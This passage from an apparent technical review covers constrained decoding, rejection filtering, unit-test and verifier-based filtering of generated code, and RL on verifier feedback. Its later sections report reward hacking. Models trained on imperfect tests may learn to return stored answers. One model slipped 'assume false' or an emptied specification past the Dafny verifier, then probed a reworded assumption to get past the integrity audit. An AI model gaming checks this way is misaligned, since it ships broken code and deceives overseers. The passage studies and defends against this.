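The best training method used the prompt only to get started. Kim and colleagues drew 10,000 texts from the prompted model and trained on those that passed, since the same number from the unprompted model would have included only about 23 passing texts. The model then trained on its own accepted texts, each weighted in proportion to g(y)/a′(y), so texts it wrote too rarely had more influence. Unlike rewarding every pass equally, this weighting discourages the model from repeating one safe text.

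The second experiment required a happy ending to a sad story. A GPT-2 model trained on short stories received openings such as "My uncle couldn't afford health care. He got sick last year." The last sentence had to score above 0.98 for positive feeling on a classifier. The acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, which cut the average number of draws per accepted story from 200 to about three. Kim and colleagues plot the distortion but give no number for it. In the plot, GUARD's stories are much closer to the ideal than those from prompting, and about as varied as the ideal's.

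The happy-ending filter guarantees only a high score from its checker, which is a trained model, so the ending may not be happy. One continuation it accepted ends "Best of luck! Ever!" Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD can still release bad text when the filter doesn't accurately capture what the user wanted. The filter for "amazing" doesn't have this weakness, because searching for a string of letters is an exact test.

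### JSON schemas and token masking

Software developers had faced a commercial version of this problem. JSON is a text format in which programs exchange data as named fields, such as {"speaker": "Okafor", "slot": 2}. A *JSON schema* lists the fields a program expects and the type of each. If a model omits a bracket or a field, the program reading its output may crash. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a mode that produced valid JSON but didn't guarantee that it matched a given schema.

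OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a new version of GPT-4o, trained to follow complicated schemas, scored 93% on the company's benchmark, while an older GPT-4 model scored below 40%. OpenAI considered 93% too unreliable for developers to build on, so it also constrained how the system chose each token, and the score rose to 100%.

The technique is called *constrained decoding* or *token masking*. The system turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. After each token, it finds which tokens could validly come next and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, if the schema requires one field called "value", the system allows an opening brace at the start but blocks one after `{"val`, where it would break the schema. OpenAI used a context-free grammar, a type that can describe brackets nested to any depth, which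 simpler pattern-matching methods generally can't.

A system that rejects whole outputs must generate each text in full before checking it, and may discard hundreds before one passes. Masking blocks invalid continuations during generation, so one pass is enough even if the model would seldom comply unaided. With masking, the guarantee depends on the program that translates the schema and the program that applies the mask. Nothing inspects the finished output unless the developer adds a check.

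### How masking distorts the output

Masking doesn't produce the ideal distribution, g. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model writes five binary digits by tossing a fair coin for each. The valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Under g, each of these 17 strings has probability 1/17. With masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and the mask then forces the other four digits to be 0. So 00000 comes up half the time, and each of the other valid strings has probability 1/32.

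The mask considers only whether a valid ending exists, while g also depends on how likely the model is to reach one. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the exact rule. Let h be the probability that the model, left to itself, turns a given beginning into a valid output. To sample from g, the system must multiply each token's probability by h after the token and divide it by h before. In the example, h is 17/32 at the start and 1/16 after a 0, so the correct probability of starting with 0 is

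1/2 × (1/16) ÷ (17/32) = 1/17.

For a real language model, computing h exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of an astronomical number of endings.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a ban on the word "malaria". Under g, a sentence starting "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" becomes less likely, because it often leads to the banned word. A mask lets the model write this beginning and blocks the natural ending only when the model reaches it.

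*AdapTrack* (2025) shows with a formula which valid outputs become more likely under masking. Masking divides an output's original probability by the share of probability that the mask leaves available at each step. Each time the mask removes half the probability, the output becomes twice as likely. This happens four times for 00000, raising its probability from 1/32 to 1/2.

Since none of those shares exceeds 1, masking never makes a valid output less likely. The distance from g to the masked distribution is therefore at most the distance from g to the original model, which is −log Z by Theorem 2. On a request where the unmasked model complies 93% of the time, the distance to the masked distribution is at most about 0.07. The training that took GPT-4o to 93% still matters with masking, because a model that usually complies needs little correction.

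The limit is 6.07 for "amazing", a constraint the model rarely meets. Kim and colleagues tested a sampler that let the model write 29 tokens freely and forced "amazing" as the 30th if it hadn't appeared yet. The sampler's distance from g was 6.06, just under the limit. Well over 99% of its texts met the constraint only because the sampler had added the word at the end.

Two recent methods use training to improve masked output. Özgü and colleagues drew 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and trained a small model to estimate h from the state of the parser, the program that tracks the grammar. Reweighting the allowed tokens by this estimate made the divergence from g four to five times smaller than with plain masking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. The mask still removes every invalid token, even when the estimate is wrong. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask on during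 reinforcement learning, so the model trains on the constrained outputs it will produce in use.

### Exceptions to the schema guarantee

OpenAI documented several exceptions in 2024. The model could refuse an unsafe request instead of returning the requested data. An output could reach its length limit before the closing brackets. When the model called several software tools at once, the calls might not match their schemas. A valid output could also contain wrong values. For example, a schema for an algebra lesson can require a list of steps, each with an explanation and a result, but it can't ensure that the algebra is correct.

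Refusals and cut-off outputs resemble requests that end in a filter's fallback. The developer's program can detect them because the system marks a refusal in a separate field and reports when it stopped early, but the system doesn't signal when a value is wrong.

Masking can even make wrong values more likely. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, warns that the model may invent content when the input has nothing to do with the schema. For example, a user might paste a recipe into a program that extracts event details. If the schema requires a date, the model can't reply that there is no event, because the mask allows only a date. The guide recommends telling the model how to handle such inputs, for instance by returning empty values, which the schema must then permit.

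By 2026 this kind of interface was a standard product. Anthropic introduced a test version in November 2025, with *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), and later made it generally available. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supports every feature of JSON schemas. OpenAI's interface can enforce a minimum and maximum for a number, except on fine-tuned models, while Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists numerical limits as unsupported. OpenAI's interface can therefore guarantee that an age lies between 0 and 120, but developers using Anthropic's must check this themselves.

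Anthropic also documents an exception for schemas that restrict a field to a fixed list of values. The output may capitalise a value differently from the list, such as "Conversation Topic 3" instead of "Conversation topic 3", and the response still finishes normally with no error. Running an ordinary schema validator on the finished output would catch this. Anthropic's grammar also doesn't cover any reasoning the model writes before its answer.

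### Checkers of partial outputs

Masking needs a checker that can judge an unfinished output. Botta and colleagues call such a checker a *process verifier* and define it as a program that accepts an unfinished output exactly when it can be completed into a valid one. They count how many times a system must call the generator to get a valid output.

Checking an output as it is generated can take far fewer calls to the generator than rejecting whole outputs. Suppose a generator produces D random binary digits, one per call, and all of them must be zero. Whole-output rejection needs 2^D attempts on average, each taking D calls. If a process verifier checks each digit as it appears, the system redraws only the digits that fail, which takes an average of two calls per digit, or 2D in all. For 20 digits, this reduces the average from about 21 million calls to 40.

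Botta and colleagues also prove that some tasks are hard without such help. In one task, a valid string of D binary digits must contain an even number of ones. The generator chooses each digit except the last as 0 or 1 with equal probability, then adds a last digit that makes the number of ones odd, unless the earlier digits match one secret string. The only way to find the secret string is to try it, so any method needs at least 2^(D−1) calls on average for some choice of that string. A process verifier that checks only the even-number rule wouldn't help, because every unfinished string has an ending that satisfies the rule, even if the generator would never produce it.

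Another task is to choose items whose weights add up to an exact total, a version of the knapsack problem. Checking a finished choice only requires adding up the weights. A perfect process verifier would also have to decide whether a partial choice can still reach the total, which is NP-hard in general. The same obstacle appears in the proof of Theorem 1, where a string begins with a list of conditions and it is hard to decide whether any values satisfy them all. Masking works well for JSON because a parser can quickly check whether a bracket or field name can come next.

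Where no exact process verifier is practical, developers can train one, but its errors may accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that picks evenly among the letters a, b and c, with c forbidden. Ideal output would contain a and b equally often on average. If a learned estimate of h is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, the system picks a about 52.4% of the time. A text of 10,000 letters would then have about 5,240 a's, whereas an ideal sample would almost never have more than 5,200. The paper's method corrects this by letting the system erase letters as well as add them. It sets the probability of each move so that, after enough moves, finished texts appear in the right proportions even if the estimates for unfinished texts are somewhat off.

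Botta and colleagues found that letting a model erase some of its output also helps it satisfy a constraint. They trained a small transformer to write balanced brackets and collected openings that it tended to complete incorrectly. The transformer completed 33% of these correctly by itself, and 92% when a learned checker could make it erase its last six tokens, up to four times per output. The gain was smaller on a more realistic task, writing test cases for a Python function, where the share of requested cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 66% to 71%. Because the learned checker can miss errors, guaranteeing balanced brackets would still require an exact check of each finished string, which a few lines of code can do.

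## Code filtered by unit tests

A *unit test* runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A system that generates code can filter its outputs with a set of unit tests and release the first program that passes them all. The filter guarantees that every released program gives the right result on the tested inputs. Users want programs that work on every input, and unit tests are an unsound checker for that specification. Program verifiers can cover all inputs, but they need a formal specification, whereas unit tests need only examples.

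*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. The task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program picked out the positive numbers but also rounded each one down to a whole number, so 2.5 became 2. It passed because the benchmark's tests used only whole numbers. Rerunning the tests wouldn't catch the error, because a fixed set of tests gives the same program the same verdict every time. In Freivalds' test of a matrix product, by contrast, each new random vector gives another chance to catch an error.

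### How many released programs are wrong

Let p now be the chance that one draw is a correct program, and let f be the chance that a wrong program passes the tests. Suppose that correct programs always pass and that draws are independent. Each draw then has three possible outcomes:

- It is correct and passes, with probability p.
- It is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
- It fails the tests, with probability r = (1 − p)(1 − f).

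The system reaches draw k only if the previous k − 1 draws failed, which has probability r^(k−1). It therefore releases a correct program on draw k with probability r^(k−1) × p, and a wrong one with probability r^(k−1) × (1 − p)f. The factor r^(k−1) appears in both, so it cancels when we compare them. The share of released programs that are wrong is the same at every draw:

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

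The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same result for a system that makes all its draws and then picks an accepted program at random. Extra draws raise the chance that the system releases a program, but not the chance that a released program is correct.

Here are three invented cases:

| Model | p | f | Pass rate, p + (1 − p)f | Released programs that are wrong |
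|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2% | 6.9% | 28% |
| After training | 60% | 2% | 60.8% | 1.3% |
| After training that taught it to exploit the tests | 60% | 20% | 68% | 12% |

Before training, the tests catch 98% of wrong programs, but more than a quarter of the released programs are still wrong because the model writes 19 wrong programs for every correct one. With ten draws per request, the system answers about 511 of every 1,000 requests, 141 of them wrongly. With 100 draws, it answers 999, 275 of them wrongly. The share of released programs that are wrong stays at 28%, but almost twice as many users receive a broken program.

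If training raises the share of generated programs that are correct (p) to 60%, the share of released programs that are wrong falls to 1.3% with the same tests. A sound checker passes no wrong programs (f = 0), so none are released, however poor the model. When the checker is unsound, the quality of the released programs depends on the model, so training can improve it.

Training can also raise f. The reward depends only on the tests, so a program that recognises the tested inputs and returns stored answers gets the same reward as a correct one. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on imperfect checkers may learn to exploit their weaknesses. In the table, wrong releases are nine times as common for a model that learns to do this as for a trained model that doesn't. The exploiting model also has the highest pass rate, so a developer who looked only at that rate would choose it.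 The share of released programs that are wrong would still be smaller than before training, and f would have to reach 57% to cancel the benefit of the higher p.

### When requests differ in difficulty

The formula uses one p for all requests. When some requests are harder than others, extra draws do increase the share of wrong releases. Stroebl and colleagues show this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator solves them on 87% of draws. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them on 13% of draws. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests.

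About 4% of released programs are wrong on the easy tasks and about 63% on the hard ones, regardless of the number of draws. But the first draw produces a passing program for 90% of the easy tasks and only 35% of the hard ones, so later draws go mostly to hard tasks. Among programs that pass on the second draw, 42% are wrong. The overall share of released programs that are wrong therefore rises from about 16% with one draw per task to 28% with unlimited draws.

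Whether another draw is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If a correct release is worth 1 and a wrong release is worth −1, the second draw is worth making, because a program that passes is still more likely to be right than wrong, but the third isn't. If a wrong release is worth −2, the system should stop after one draw, even if compute is unlimited.

### HumanEval and MBPP

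Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks. Both have extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. The researchers filtered programs with the original tests, then used the extended tests to judge whether those that passed were correct. For most models, they used at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

The weaker a model was on a single draw, the more of its passing programs were wrong, and this relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Even with unlimited draws, some weak models could never match one attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, because GPT-4o's single attempts were right more often than the weak models' *passing* programs. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. Besides logic errors like the rounding error above, typical faults included mishandling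 an empty list and running too slowly on large inputs.

To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct release a value of 1, each wrong release a penalty between 0 and 8, and no release a value of 0. The best number was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. At high enough penalties, the best number was zero, meaning the system would do better not to answer. For some models, including the Code Llama family, the share of wrong releases rose only slowly with more attempts, so the best number was much higher at low penalties.

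These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best number of attempts depends on the model, the tests and the cost. Iyengar's later work supports the general limit but gives a different picture of how training affects f, the share of *wrong programs that pass*. On HumanEval's original tests, f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This does not contradict the straight-line result from Stroebl and colleagues, which concerns the share of *passing programs that are wrong*. That share also depends on p.

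Both can be true at once. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with f = 1.5%, and a strong one is right 85% of the time with f = 31%. The formula gives an error rate of about 12% among the weak model's releases and 5% among the strong model's. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests miss a larger share of them, possibly because they are subtler. The middle row of the table is therefore probably optimistic, because it assumes that training raises p and leaves f at 2%. A rise in f doesn't prove that a model has learned to cheat. Iyengar advises measuring the checker's errors again whenever the model changes.

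Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs from the competitive-programming benchmark CodeContests against its public tests and then against the full set. The public tests let through no wrong programs on most tasks but many on a few. With tests this strict, the share of tasks solved kept rising with the computing budget, from 2.9% at the smallest to 15.3% at the largest, which was 64 times as big. But Iyengar's score treats releasing a wrong program as no worse than releasing none, so it can't show when further attempts start to do more harm than good.

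### Better tests

Since f depends on the tests as well as the model, a developer can reduce it by writing better tests. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) uses a model to search for inputs on which candidate programs produce different outputs. One such input revealed an error in a program that had passed the benchmark's whole test suite.

Adding tests of the same kind may achieve little. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programming tasks with a false premise, where a model also wrote the tests used to choose among 64 candidate programs. Adding tests barely reduced the number of wrong choices, because the new tests shared the false premise. Measuring f also requires a better check than the filter itself. If Stroebl and colleagues had used the original HumanEval tests both to filter programs and to grade them, every released program would have counted as correct.

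### Solving problems by repeated sampling

When a checker is reliable, many draws can turn a weak model into a useful one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k draws, known as *pass@k*. To estimate it for one problem, they made N draws, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k draws includes a correct one:

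1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten draws, two of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. They then averaged over problems.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from public software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one draw and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Repeated sampling could also be cheaper. Five draws per problem from the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. On CodeContests, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one draw and 7.1% with 10,000, while the older Pythia models solved none even with 10,000.

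The gains depend on having a checker. On a set of mathematics problems with no automatic checker, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 draws and to 98.4% in 10,000. But a system has to choose one answer, and when Brown and colleagues chose the most common answer or used a trained scoring model, the better result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. For code, they counted a problem as solved if any draw passed the tests, so their figures include any wrong programs that the tests missed.

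### Whether training solves new problems

Reinforcement learning on a checker's verdict usually raises pass@1, the chance that a single sample succeeds. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only increases the frequency of solutions the model already produced occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with a few draws, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 draws. In a separate experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. The starting model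 also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could already write them.

A lucky guess can produce the right answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the starting model answered 25 such problems correctly and gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of them. For code, they argue that a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. This is less certain when k, the number of samples per problem, is large. If wrong programs pass 2% of the time on a problem the model can't solve, 128 samples will include a passing program about 92% of the time. Yue and colleagues reduced this risk by using the extended tests for HumanEval and MBPP.

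*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the hardest problems contribute little to training. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the size of each update depends on how far an attempt's reward is above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the problem produces no update. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will fail every attempt in a group of eight 92% of the time. Updates from easier problems still change the model and can make the rare solution even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes to prevent this by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such problems.

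Later experiments suggest that this outcome isn't inevitable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 draws. Standard training made some of them solvable, but as training continued, the model became unable to solve a growing number of problems that it could solve before. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded the set of solvable problems.

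Their own tests covered five models with seven or eight billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by only 0.5 points on average, but results varied widely. For Qwen3-8B on one competition's problems, pass@256 rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, while for a Llama model on another benchmark it fell from 73.6% to 55.4%.

Cai and colleagues then added three rounds of help from a teacher. In each round, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 draws, trained it on worked solutions to about 20 of them, and resumed reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a test problem, the trained models solved 226, though they failed 38 that the starting models had solved. Because the training included a teacher's solutions, these results don't show that the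 checker's reward alone would have produced the gains. They fit Yue and colleagues' finding that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its starting model at every k they tested.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new solution. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 draws on average, the problem will appear unsolvable in 77% of sets of 256 draws. If training raises the model's chance to one in 100, it will find a solution in 92% of those sets. Researchers could disagree about whether this is a new ability or an old one that appears more often, but either way it is a large improvement for a filter with a budget of 256 draws.

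Much of the evidence comes from small open models, although Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in Magistral Medium, which was close to the frontier in 2025. Some comparisons are also tiny. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result "decisive", but it used 30 problems, and the gain at pass@1 was 2.1 points. For code, *LUMOS* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and imitation of good examples gave similar single-draw results on HumanEval, but imitation pulled ahead as the number of draws grew.

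### Choosing a model for the filter

A developer who filters anyway has to decide which model to run and how many draws to allow. Suppose half of all requests are easy and half are hard, and the starting model is right on 30% of draws for easy requests and 2% for hard ones. Training raises the success rate on easy requests to 90% but reduces the rate on hard ones to zero, which is the worst outcome that Yue and colleagues' results suggest.

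With a sound checker and two draws, the trained model answers about 50% of requests and the starting model 27%. From seven draws on, the starting model is ahead, and with 100 draws it answers 93% while the trained model remains at 50%. Neither releases a wrong program. If the filter instead uses unit tests that pass 2% of wrong programs, the results, to the nearest per cent, are:

| Model and budget | Correct program | Wrong program | No program |
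|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 2 draws | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Trained model, 2 draws | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| Starting model, 100 draws | 73% | 27% | 1% |
| Trained model, 100 draws | 50% | 43% | 7% |

With 100 draws, the starting model releases more correct programs than any of the other three options, but also far more wrong ones than either model does with two draws. The additional correct programs come from the hard requests, where about half of the programs that pass the tests are wrong. For the trained model, extra draws on hard requests can only add wrong programs, because every program that passes is wrong. The starting model with 100 draws is the best option if wrong programs do no harm, but the trained model with two draws is best if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

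The developer could also use both models, starting with the trained one and switching to the other if the first few draws fail. Iyengar shows that adding a second model helps only if it does better on the problems the first one still fails. Different models often fail on the same problems. On mathematics, mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B gained 1.6 points, compared with the five points predicted by assuming their failures were independent.

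## Programs verified in Dafny and Nagini

Program verifiers avoid the main weakness of unit tests by covering every possible input. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in. Nagini is a verifier for Python programs, and Verus is one for Rust programs. Most systems that pair these tools with a language model have used the verifier only at inference time, to filter outputs or guide search. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, also trained models on the verifier's output and describe the results in unusual detail.

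### What the verifier proves about an array search

This Dafny program, adapted from one of their examples, looks for a number in an array and returns its position:

```
method Search(numbers: array<int>, target: int) returns (pos: int)
  ensures 0 <= pos <= numbers.Length
  ensures pos < numbers.Length ==> numbers[pos] == target
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> numbers[j] != target
{
  pos := 0;
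  while pos < numbers.Length && numbers[pos] != target
    invariant 0 <= pos <= numbers.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> numbers[j] != target
    decreases numbers.Length - pos
  {
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

The three `ensures` lines are the specification. They are *postconditions*, which must hold when the program finishes. The result must lie between zero and the array's length. If it is less than the length, the target must be at that position. No position before the result may hold the target. A search for 7 in [4, 7, 7] must therefore return 1, and a search for 9 must return 3, the array's length, which means "not found". A specification can also include *preconditions*, which limit the inputs the program has to handle.

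The *implementation* is the code that runs. It starts at position 0 and moves along until it reaches the target or the end. The `invariant` and `decreases` lines are *proof annotations*. The verifier needs them for its proof, but they don't change what the program does. An invariant is a statement that stays true throughout a loop.

From all this Dafny derives *proof obligations*, logical statements that together imply that the program meets its specification. It passes them to an automatic prover called an SMT solver. For this program they amount to the following:

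1. The program never reads outside the array. It reads `numbers[pos]` only after testing that `pos` is less than the length.
2. Both invariants hold before the loop starts. Position 0 is in range, and no positions come before it.
3. Each pass keeps them true. The loop continues only if the number at `pos` isn't the target, so when `pos` grows by one, there is still no target before it.
4. The loop ends, because the distance to the end of the array shrinks on every pass and can't fall below zero.
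5. The postconditions hold when the loop ends. Either `pos` equals the length or the target is at `pos`, and the second invariant rules out an earlier match.

If the solver proves all five, the program meets its specification for every array and every target. Without the second invariant, the code would still be correct, but Dafny would reject it because it couldn't prove the third postcondition. A rejection can therefore mean that the code is wrong or that the proof is incomplete.

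"Every input" means every input to this program. If the user next asks for a program that finds the last match, the verifier has to check that program from scratch. An acceptance also applies only to inputs that the specification covers. *Re:Form* (2025), an earlier project that trained models on Dafny's feedback, notes that verified code can still misbehave on other inputs. If our search had a precondition that the array isn't empty, Dafny could accept a version that crashes on an empty one.

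### A reward for partial proofs

Ma and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In *annotation repair*, the model receives a specification and a correct implementation, and writes only the annotations. In *code generation*, it receives the specification and writes everything else. In both tasks, it has up to 20 turns in which it can call the verifier, read the errors, run the program and submit several versions, of which the best counts.

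A reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection gives a weak model little to learn from, since GRPO makes no update when every attempt at a task gets the same reward. A program that lacks one invariant would also get the same reward as one that doesn't compile. The researchers therefore compute an *obligation ratio* from the verifier's error report. They sort obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as staying inside the array), loop invariants and termination. Before the model starts, they count the number N of obligations the task leaves open in each category. If the verifier then reports e failures in a category, that category scores (N − e)/N, or zero if e is larger than N. The obligation ratio is the weighted average of these scores.

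In code generation, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and the other two categories 0.25. Suppose a task has four postconditions and two preconditions, and a submission fails one of each. Its ratio is (1 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 1/2) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. Because the counts are fixed in advance, a model can't raise its ratio by adding trivial obligations, such as the invariant `true`.

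Annotation repair adds *hidden probes*, which are annotations from a reference proof that the model never sees. The training program inserts each probe into the submission as an assertion, and the verifier checks whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it. In the array search, one probe would be that no position before `pos` holds the target. If it were inserted as an invariant instead, it would help to prove itself, because a verifier may assume all of a loop's invariants at the start of a pass when checking that they still hold at the end. The researchers drop any probe that the verifier can prove without annotations. This removes about two-thirds of the probes on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and leaves most of its repair tasks with no probes.

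Partial credit can rank programs in the wrong order. One logged task was to find two numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a target. The model's first program used a method that works only on sorted arrays, yet its obligation ratio was 1.0, because all the errors were in invariants the model had added, which the ratio doesn't count. A later program with the right algorithm but too few annotations scored 0.67. Neither passed the verifier. Full verification gets a bonus of 2, twice the highest possible ratio, to keep the model working towards complete proofs.

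### An audit that overrides the verifier

A model can also pass verification by changing what it has to prove. It might delete a postcondition or write `assume false`, which makes the verifier assume a falsehood is true. Anything follows from a falsehood, so the proof succeeds whatever the code does.

Ma and colleagues run an *integrity audit* on every submission to catch both. One half compares the specification with the original, clause by clause. The other half searches for a list of banned constructs that let a claim through without proof. The penalties put the possible results in this order:

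| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Contains a banned construct | −2 or lower |

The logs include submissions that Dafny accepted and the audit rejected. One was an almost empty file. The specification was missing, and Dafny reported success because there was nothing to prove. Another came from an impossible task, which asked for a method that takes any two numbers more than 2 apart and returns a whole number whose square lies strictly between them. No such number exists for 4 and 8, because the next square after 4 is 9. The model's reasoning reached this conclusion, and its submission used `assume false`. Dafny reported success, but the audit lowered the score to −3. In the next turn, the model's reasoning explored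 whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check, and it reached its length limit before submitting anything else.

Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on model size. Training reduced this to nearly zero for the largest model, which has 35 billion parameters. These figures are averages, like a pass rate, so a developer who filters with Dafny also needs to keep running the audit, which is part of the trusted base. The audit's comparison of specifications is exact, but its search for banned constructs is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge, because it relies on a list that has to cover every loophole in the language.

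### Results on held-out tasks

The main experiments used the 35-billion-parameter model, an open model from the Qwen family. On DafnyBench, the researchers compared their reward with two other ways of training it. Each figure is the share of held-out tasks on which the final submission passed both the verifier and the audit.

| Training | Code generation | Annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
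| Imitation of reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Reward for acceptance only | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Obligation ratio, audit and bonus | 93.5% | 76.7% |

For code generation, the model trained with the detailed reward solved 28 more of the 124 tasks than the one trained with the accept-or-reject reward. For annotation repair, the gap was two tasks out of 129, which could easily be chance. Imitation training made the model worse at both. Ma and colleagues suggest that finished proofs show what a solution looks like but not how to fix a failing one.

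The second benchmark, SWE-Proof, starts from 500 real issues in Python projects. Each task has a Nagini specification of the behaviour a fix should produce. The median length is 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. During training, the success rate rose from 56.3% to 100% on code generation and from 3.1% to 68.8% on annotation repair. Almost no repairs verified at first, so the early learning on that task must have come from partial credit.

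Part of the gain in code generation came from a second model. The researchers trained a copy on annotation repair, froze its parameters and used it as a *proof specialist*. Whenever the main model submits a program, the specialist replaces the annotations with its own, and the better of the two versions counts. On one sorting task, the specialist added one invariant, that every number already placed is no larger than any number still waiting, and the program verified. A model trained without the specialist never found that invariant in five submissions. Without the specialist, the scores were 88.7% on DafnyBench and 87.5% on SWE-Proof. Users don't have to trust the specialist, because its versions go through the same verifier and audit.

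### If the verifier stops running

The 93.5% score on DafnyBench leaves eight of the 124 tasks unsolved. The held-out set includes the impossible squares task, where failure is the correct result. The other failures look much like verified programs, so a user can't tell the two apart unless the verifier runs, as with the GCD proofs.

Switching off the verifier would also lower the pass rate. The model reached 93.5% with up to 20 turns to read the verifier's error reports and try again. In the last quarter of the training run, its first submission verified in only 66.9% of held-out DafnyBench episodes, up from 52.8% in the first quarter. On SWE-Proof the figure was 82.5%. Even these numbers may overstate how well the model would do without the verifier, since it could call the verifier before its first submission. A developer who trained on the verifier's output and then deployed the model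 alone should expect a pass rate closer to 67% than to 93.5% on tasks like DafnyBench's.

The 100% on SWE-Proof comes from a held-out set of 109 tasks, according to Ma and colleagues. With no failures in 109 independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of programs left unverified is 1 − 0.05^(1/109), or about 2.7%.

However, the reported scores don't fit a set of 109 tasks. With one attempt per task, 61 successes would be 56.0% and 62 would be 56.9%, so no count gives the starting score of 56.3%. The scores of 56.3%, 87.5% and 100% match 18, 28 and 32 tasks out of 32, and both repair scores are multiples of 1/32. If the 100% comes from 32 tasks, the bound is 8.9%.

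Either bound is probably too low, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on the same held-out tasks. They tested every five steps in runs of 110 to 185 steps, so they had 22 to 37 scores to choose from. A perfect score is much more likely among 30 results than in a single fresh test. Choosing a checkpoint this way doesn't affect a filter's guarantee.

### New languages and real patches

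To see whether the training carried over, the researchers ran the models unchanged on verified versions of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Code generation rose from 67.9% for the untrained model to 92.4% in Dafny, and from 40.7% to 54.4% in Nagini. Verus, a verifier for Rust, was the hardest test because neither it nor Rust had appeared in the training. Code generation in Verus rose from 17.2% to 36.6% on 93 tasks, a difference too large to put down to chance. Annotation repair in Verus rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, which could well be chance.

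Some of the skill transfers, perhaps the habit of stating what a loop preserves, but the model that verified 93.5% of its Dafny tasks failed nearly two-thirds of those in Verus. On the Verus code tasks, 70.4% of its turns contained no action that the system could execute, up from 51.0% before training. The guarantee on accepted programs does not depend on this transfer, because it comes from Verus and not from the model.

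In a further experiment on real software, the model had to submit a verified Nagini program that captured the behaviour required by each SWE-Proof issue and a patch to the project's own code. A patch resolved the issue if it passed the project's tests, which the model never saw. With the specialist's help, the share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5% during training, and the share of Nagini programs that verified rose from 76.1% to a best of 88.1%.

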